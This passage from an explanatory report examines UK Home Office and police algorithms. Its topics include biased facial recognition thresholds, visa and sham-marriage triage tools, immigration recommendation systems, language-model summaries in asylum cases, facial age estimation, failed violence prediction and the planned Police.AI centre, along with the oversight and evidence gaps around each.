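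### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's main defence is that trained people review every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. It says these safeguards existed before the test, and that police have since reissued training and guidance. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its report cannot show how many false matches the reviewers catch.

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in a parliamentary answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. That is formally correct, but the Home Office bought the algorithm and commissioned the test that exposed its bias.

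The Home Office did not tell the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about the problem. Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, learned of it only about a week before speaking publicly on 5 December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the office's regular contact with the department and the police. Because the ICO had not been told, it could not challenge the decision to restore a biased setting.

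### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office is spending £26 million on a new national facial matching service, which will use an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm too. According to the Home Office's summary of the results, *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), police can use it with high accuracy at settings that show no significant difference between demographic groups.

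By November 2026 the Home Office was describing the new algorithm as "without bias", which goes further than the test summary. A test can miss a small but real difference, and the result holds only at certain settings. Cognitec's false matches also showed no significant difference between groups at 0.85. The summary does not give the error rates needed to work out how many true matches police must give up to use the fairer setting. It also leaves later changes to the settings to the police. If forces again complain of too few leads, they could again ask for a lower threshold. The planned duty to test for bias would help only if it covers the setting police use.

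The timetable has slipped. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational testing early in 2026. In March Jones said testing would happen "in the coming months", and in November the department said forces could roll out the algorithm from 2027.

### What inspectors and auditors found

According to police documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from a face search of the national database. In January 2026, police arrested the wrong person after a retrospective search. Even before that, the lack of reports was weak reassurance, because it depended on forces recognising their own mistakes and recording what had led to them.

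The Home Secretary had already asked the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches, and Jones said the inspectors would look for wrongful arrests. In 2025 HMICFRS had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search available databases before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported.

Its findings in November 2026 were much less favourable. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises them in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied on those matches without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and some kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

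The finding on over-reliance weakens the Home Office's defence, which depends on officers treating a match only as a lead. Poor records make the problem harder to measure, since a wrongly suspected person may have no way to find out that the investigation began with a face search.

The Information Commissioner's Office reached similar conclusions about record-keeping and retention. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. It asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training and checks on accuracy and bias. Forces complied better with data protection law in live deployments than in retrospective searches, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported,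 although retrospective search is older and far more widely used.

Leicestershire Police, one of the five, began trialling facial recognition about a decade ago. The regulator still had to recommend that the force's policy document cover searches of the Police National Database, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

### Passport and immigration photographs

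Police can also ask for searches of photographs that people supplied for reasons unrelated to crime. Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* reports campaigners' estimate that the Home Office holds about 58 million passport photographs and 92 million from immigration and visa records. Together these collections are several times larger than the custody database.

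Police search immigration photographs far less often than custody images. Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* (2025) reports 34 searches of immigration photographs in the first four and a half months of 2025, compared with about 25,000 searches of custody images a month.

The objection is mainly about consent and disclosure. People who apply for passports have little reason to expect the police to search their photographs, and neither Parliament nor the public had been told about the searches. Big Brother Watch and Privacy International called for a moratorium in 2025, and the Home Office replied that it was working on a policy. Tony Porter, a former assistant chief constable, had also told Liberty Investigates, in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, that the government should explain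 why such searches are legitimate or risk losing public trust.

### Checks by phone

Operator-initiated facial recognition lets officers search the database on the street. In South Wales and Gwent it is part of the iPatrol app, and Merseyside Police put it on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area. In May 2026 the Met was still planning its trial in London, according to *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026).

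This is technically easier than identifying someone from CCTV, because the officer can take a clear picture at close range. In the Cognitec test, the top match was the right person in 1,133 of 1,135 searches using photographs of this kind. But a false match here affects both the person in front of the officer and the person in the database. Someone with no criminal record could be mistaken for a wanted suspect and have to prove otherwise on the spot.

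Merseyside Police says its officers use the app only after trying all other reasonable ways to identify someone. A West Midlands Police officer described a broader use to the force's ethics committee, saying that officers at a protest could use the app if they had a policing purpose and reasonably believed the group would cause disruption. Police could then check someone in the group who had done nothing disruptive.

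The Home Office says it has no plans for a national rollout and leaves the decision to individual forces. But papers from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that the department has repeatedly discussed a national rollout with police chiefs. The Home Office also had the Idemia algorithm tested for both phone checks and retrospective searches. Daragh Murray, Fussey's co-author on the review of the Met's live trials, objected that forces were adopting the app while the government was still consulting on the law that would govern it.

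## Algorithms that sort people: visas, immigration enforcement and crime prediction

The Home Office also sorts people with algorithms that do not use faces. Someone stopped after a false face match can show officers that the watchlist photograph is of somebody else, but an applicant with a wrong risk rating has no comparable evidence and often does not know that the rating exists.

### The visa streaming tool

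Until August 2020, Home Office software gave visa applications a red, amber or green rating before an official decided them. Officials had to scrutinise red applications for longer and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

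The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one was automatically rated red. For everyone else, nationality could contribute to a red or amber rating alongside other factors, whose weights the department did not reveal. Equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but it lets ministers authorise closer examination of some nationalities. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

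A nationality could join the list because of a high number of "adverse events". These included overstaying, unauthorised work and visa refusals, so the Home Office's own decisions could add to the count. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications from each are equally weak. Country A is on the list, so officials examine its applications closely and refuse 80 of the weak ones. They look quickly at those from country B and refuse 20. Country A now has four times as many adverse events, although its applicants were no worse, and that record helps keep it on the list.

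The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that the loop made the results irrational. They also said ministers had authorised only extra scrutiny, but the ratings were influencing decisions. The chief inspector of borders had written in 2017 that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

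The gap in approval rates is consistent with that criticism but does not prove it. If the software was good at finding weak applications, officials would have refused more of them even without seeing a colour. Hiding the rating from officials in a random sample of cases would have shown how much the colour itself affected their decisions.

No court ruled on the arguments. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and that nationality would play no part in the meantime. In the letter, quoted in Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, they said the redesign did not mean that the home secretary accepted the allegations.

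The replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, sorts visit visa applications by their likely complexity. David Neal, then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that it mostly worked well, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. But in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), he criticised the lack of routine checks on the system's effectiveness and recommended regular reviews of its equality impact assessments. The Home Office extended the system in April 2025 to people applying to join refugee relatives, according to its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

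Home Office minister Seema Malhotra said in a parliamentary answer that neither the old tool nor its replacement for visit visas used AI (Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*). A list of countries and a rule that counted refusals against them were enough to create the feedback loop. Safeguards that apply only to machine learning would therefore miss this kind of problem.

### Choosing which couples to investigate

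The Home Office still uses an algorithm to help decide which engaged couples to investigate for a sham marriage, in which the couple have no genuine relationship and marry to get around immigration law. Registrars must refer a proposed marriage if one partner has limited or no immigration status, unless an exemption applies. The software assesses what the couple said when they gave notice, any suspicions the registrar reported, and other information such as flights they have taken together. It then rates the couple red or green, which official guidance calls "fail" or "pass".

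A green rating leaves the usual 28-day notice period unchanged. A red rating can lead the Home Office to extend the period to 70 days, ask for evidence and interview both partners. If either partner fails to cooperate without a reasonable excuse, the couple cannot marry on that notice and must start again.

Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from Public Law Project, a legal charity that began asking for documents in 2020. Its *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021) reported that the software rated some nationalities red much more often than others. The charity's *Written evidence (NTL0046)* says that couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationality received red ratings in 20% to 25% of cases.

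Later disclosures showed that the tool was a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from part of the data on past cases. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* records that possible bias in those cases remained a concern. If officials were quicker to suspect some nationalities, a model trained on their decisions can reproduce that pattern even without nationality as an input.

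The Home Office named only two of the tool's eight criteria: the age difference between the partners and the number of flights they had shared. It said that organisers of sham marriages could use the rest to coach couples. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals over information requests, accepted this argument in 2023. It also accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that publishing the criteria would help, because bias could equally come from the referrals. The Upper Tribunal upheld that decision in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). Both rulings were about access to information, so they did not settle whether the tool complies with equality law.

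A higher red rate for Greek couples does not prove that the tool is unfair to them. It is more useful to compare what share of red-rated couples of each nationality turn out to be genuine. If investigators clear 80% of flagged Greek couples but only 40% of the others, the software is putting Greek couples through needless investigations. The Home Office told the information regulator that its only review of nationalities was the one in its equality assessment.

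By 2023 the department was using six criteria and said that staff had manually reviewed every red rating since at least the end of 2021. The Home Office's current guidance, *Marriage investigations (accessible)* (2025, updated May 2026), still includes the triage and requires extra scrutiny by a decision maker before an extension. Human review is a safeguard because it prevents the software from starting an investigation by itself, but its value depends on how often reviewers overturn a red rating.

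### IPIC and the cost of saying no

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives status to EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. The system uses records about detention, health and vulnerability, and location data from people's GPS tags. It also uses ethnicity data, according to EIN.

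An official then decides whether to accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* found that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Accepting is the easier choice for a caseworker with a large backlog. Requiring a reason for both decisions would remove that imbalance. The share of recommendations that officials reject would give some idea of whether their review is meaningful.

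Privacy International, which campaigns on surveillance and data rights, obtained this information after a year of requests and a complaint to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Home Office still would not say which actions IPIC recommends, arguing that migrants might submit false information to get a better result. The group replied that knowing what the system recommends would not reveal how it reaches a recommendation. That is a good argument for releasing a list of decisions, but not for releasing the detailed rules. In 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold the remaining material.

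Privacy International made a broader complaint in August 2025, described in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. It challenges the processing of personal data by IPIC and a second tool that helps officials review electronic tagging. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator could ban the Home Office from using the algorithms unlawfully. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026.

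### Language models in asylum cases

The Home Office has tested its asylum tools more openly. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who used each tool with staff who did not, in pilots between May and December 2024:

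| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists read every interview summary before caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left something out. Quality checks then found that decisions were of a similar standard with and without the tool. That result is encouraging, but it covers only the summaries that passed the specialists' check, so it doesn't measure how caseworkers would handle the other 9%.

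Critics often cite the evaluation's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which was about six of the 26 survey respondents. The time savings are uncertain too, because staff logged their own times and the Home Office did not choose the offices to be representative. The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

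The policy search went to all asylum decision makers in 2025, and the summaries became operational on 27 April 2026. In a parliamentary answer the next day, the asylum minister Alex Norris (2026, in *Asylum*) said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they should catch an important omission. But staff in the pilot spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts, and some of that saving may come from reading them less closely. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made them slower to check.

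Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, identify the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. They object that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tools or let them correct a summary of their own interview. The department says it has completed equality assessments, but Alsherif and Deen found none published. Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation where Alsherif works, obtained a legal opinion in March 2026 that the tools are probably unlawful, though no court has tested it. As EIN reported, the opinion stresses that both tools create new text for the decision maker, which challenges the department's claim that they are only an aid. An official who makes the final decision may still miss a fact that the summary left out.

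### Estimating whether an asylum seeker is a child

Some asylum seekers arrive without documents and say they are under 18. Children are entitled to separate accommodation and extra protection, so treating a child as an adult can be dangerous, and placing an adult among children also carries risks. On 29 May 2026 the Home Office published a guide to how it intends to use facial age estimation in initial decisions about age. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the software converts a photograph into numbers and returns an estimated age.

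The department planned to test the technology during 2026 and, if the tests succeeded, to start using it at the border in 2027. It has a contract with Cognitec, which also supplied the racially biased algorithm for searching custody photographs. According to InternetUA's *Британія перевірятиме вік мігрантів за допомогою ШІ* (2026), the journalism group Lighthouse Reports analysed tests of Cognitec's age software and found that it classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds in photographs from the US border as adults. The software could class more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, compared with under a quarter of those from Eastern Europe.

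The Home Office's own tests also showed worse performance for some groups, notably Africans, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). InternetUA reports that the average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa reached 4.6 years. An overestimate of that size would put a 17-year-old girl's age at nearly 22.

Officials can reduce the danger by treating someone as an adult only when the estimate is well above 18. A cut-off of 20 would not protect that girl, while 25 probably would, but it would leave many young adults unclassified. Choosing a cut-off is much like choosing a face-match threshold, and the department should publish the error rates for each group at the cut-off it plans to use.

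The Home Office says the scans will not replace human judgement and that officials will treat anyone of uncertain age as a child until further assessment, according to hashmag.gr's *Η Βρετανία σχεδιάζει να σαρώσει τα πρόσωπα των αιτούντων άσυλο*. This helps only if officers recognise when an age is uncertain, and a precise-looking estimate of 22 could make a hesitant officer more confident than the evidence justifies.

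In June, Foxglove, Human Rights Watch and about 60 other organisations wrote to Norris to oppose the plan (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*). In October, Foxglove said in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the home secretary was still refusing to publish the impact assessments.

### Predicting who will be violent

The best documented British failure of crime prediction is the National Data Analytics Solution, which West Midlands Police led with Home Office money. One of its models used police records to estimate who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. The aim was to offer those people help before anyone got hurt.

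The developers had reported that up to 75% of the people the model flagged would go on to commit a violent offence. In 2020 they found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, the figure fell below 20%, Matt Burgess reported in Wired that August. The force had not used the model in operations.

Serious violence is rare, a difficulty that better code could not have solved. Suppose a model assesses 100,000 people, of whom 200 will commit a serious offence. It correctly flags 100 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, or 998 people. About 91% of the people flagged would then be flagged by mistake. A list like this might still be useful for offering voluntary support, but it would be a very poor basis for surveillance or searches.

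West Midlands had an ethics committee of outside experts and community members that examined the force's data projects and published its papers. It unanimously rejected a proposal to continue developing the model in its existing form. The developers found the coding error themselves, but they had to report it to the committee and justify going on. The committee's advice did not bind the chief constable, and most forces had no equivalent.

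The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to list suspected gang members and score them by their risk of violence. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of those listed were Black, and the Information Commissioner's Office found serious breaches of data protection law the same year. In 2022 the Met settled a case supported by Liberty by conceding that it had operated the database unlawfully. It stopped using the matrix in 2024 and adopted a different method of assessing violent offenders.

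In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee described police use of these technologies as a "new Wild West". Its report, *Technology rules?*, counted more than 30 public bodies and programmes with some role in governing them, but found no minimum scientific or ethical standards for a tool to meet before use. The committee wanted a compulsory public register of algorithms and a national body to certify them. The government rejected most of its recommendations.

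*Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, says that several forces already use predictive analytics for purposes such as forecasting demand and managing the risk of domestic abuse. It warns that models trained on incomplete or selective crime records can learn false patterns. Forecasting the number of emergency calls on a Friday night is much less intrusive than scoring a named person, though both are often called predictive policing.

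### Police.AI

The government now wants police to adopt AI much faster. Its January 2026 white paper said policing was "radically under-utilising technology and data", partly because each force makes its own decisions. Police.AI, the National Centre for AI in Policing, is meant to change that by building and testing tools and helping successful ones spread. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports a budget of £115 million over three years, but RUSI puts it at £125 million. The Home Office expected the centre to be running by spring 2026.

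The Home Office says AI will free six million police hours a year. That is about 3,000 full-time jobs, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, or around 40 hours a year for each of the roughly 147,000 officers in England and Wales. The department expects the savings to come from tasks such as reviewing CCTV, preparing case files, classifying crimes, transcribing and translating, and sorting material for disclosure to the defence.

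A saving of less than an hour a week is plausible, but it is a forecast. The time officers spend checking the software's work would reduce the saving. Disclosure is particularly risky, because missing one document that helps the defence can lead to a wrongful conviction. The six million hours should therefore count only if the quality of the work does not fall. Testing that requires comparison groups like those in the asylum pilots, but larger. RUSI adds that cutting paperwork could leave police with poorer records, and so poorer data for the AI.

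Computer Weekly also reports stronger objections from Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty and the Conservative MP David Davis. Ehrlich said that police attempts to use AI and facial recognition had been "plagued by failure". Davis recalled the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted subpostmasters of theft and fraud on evidence from faulty accounting software. Shabana Mahmood gave critics further grounds for concern when she told Tony Blair that AI could help ensure that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times".

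The centre will also create a registry of the AI that police forces use and the steps they took to make sure it was reliable. That would meet part of the Lords committee's request, four years late. People could have learned from a registry that the violence prediction model existed, but it would have taken a competent test to find out that it did not work.

Police.AI is supposed to provide such tests, but it will also build tools and promote their use, which gives it a reason to test its own products leniently. Police learned the extent of the racial bias in their custody image searches from an outside laboratory, but the plans Computer Weekly describes do not name a similar outside tester for Police.AI's work. The data protection regulator, the policing inspectorate and the courts can still intervene, though mostly after a force has started using a tool. The planned statute focuses on biometrics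 and similar technologies, so it may not cover software that summarises a case file or predicts who will offend.
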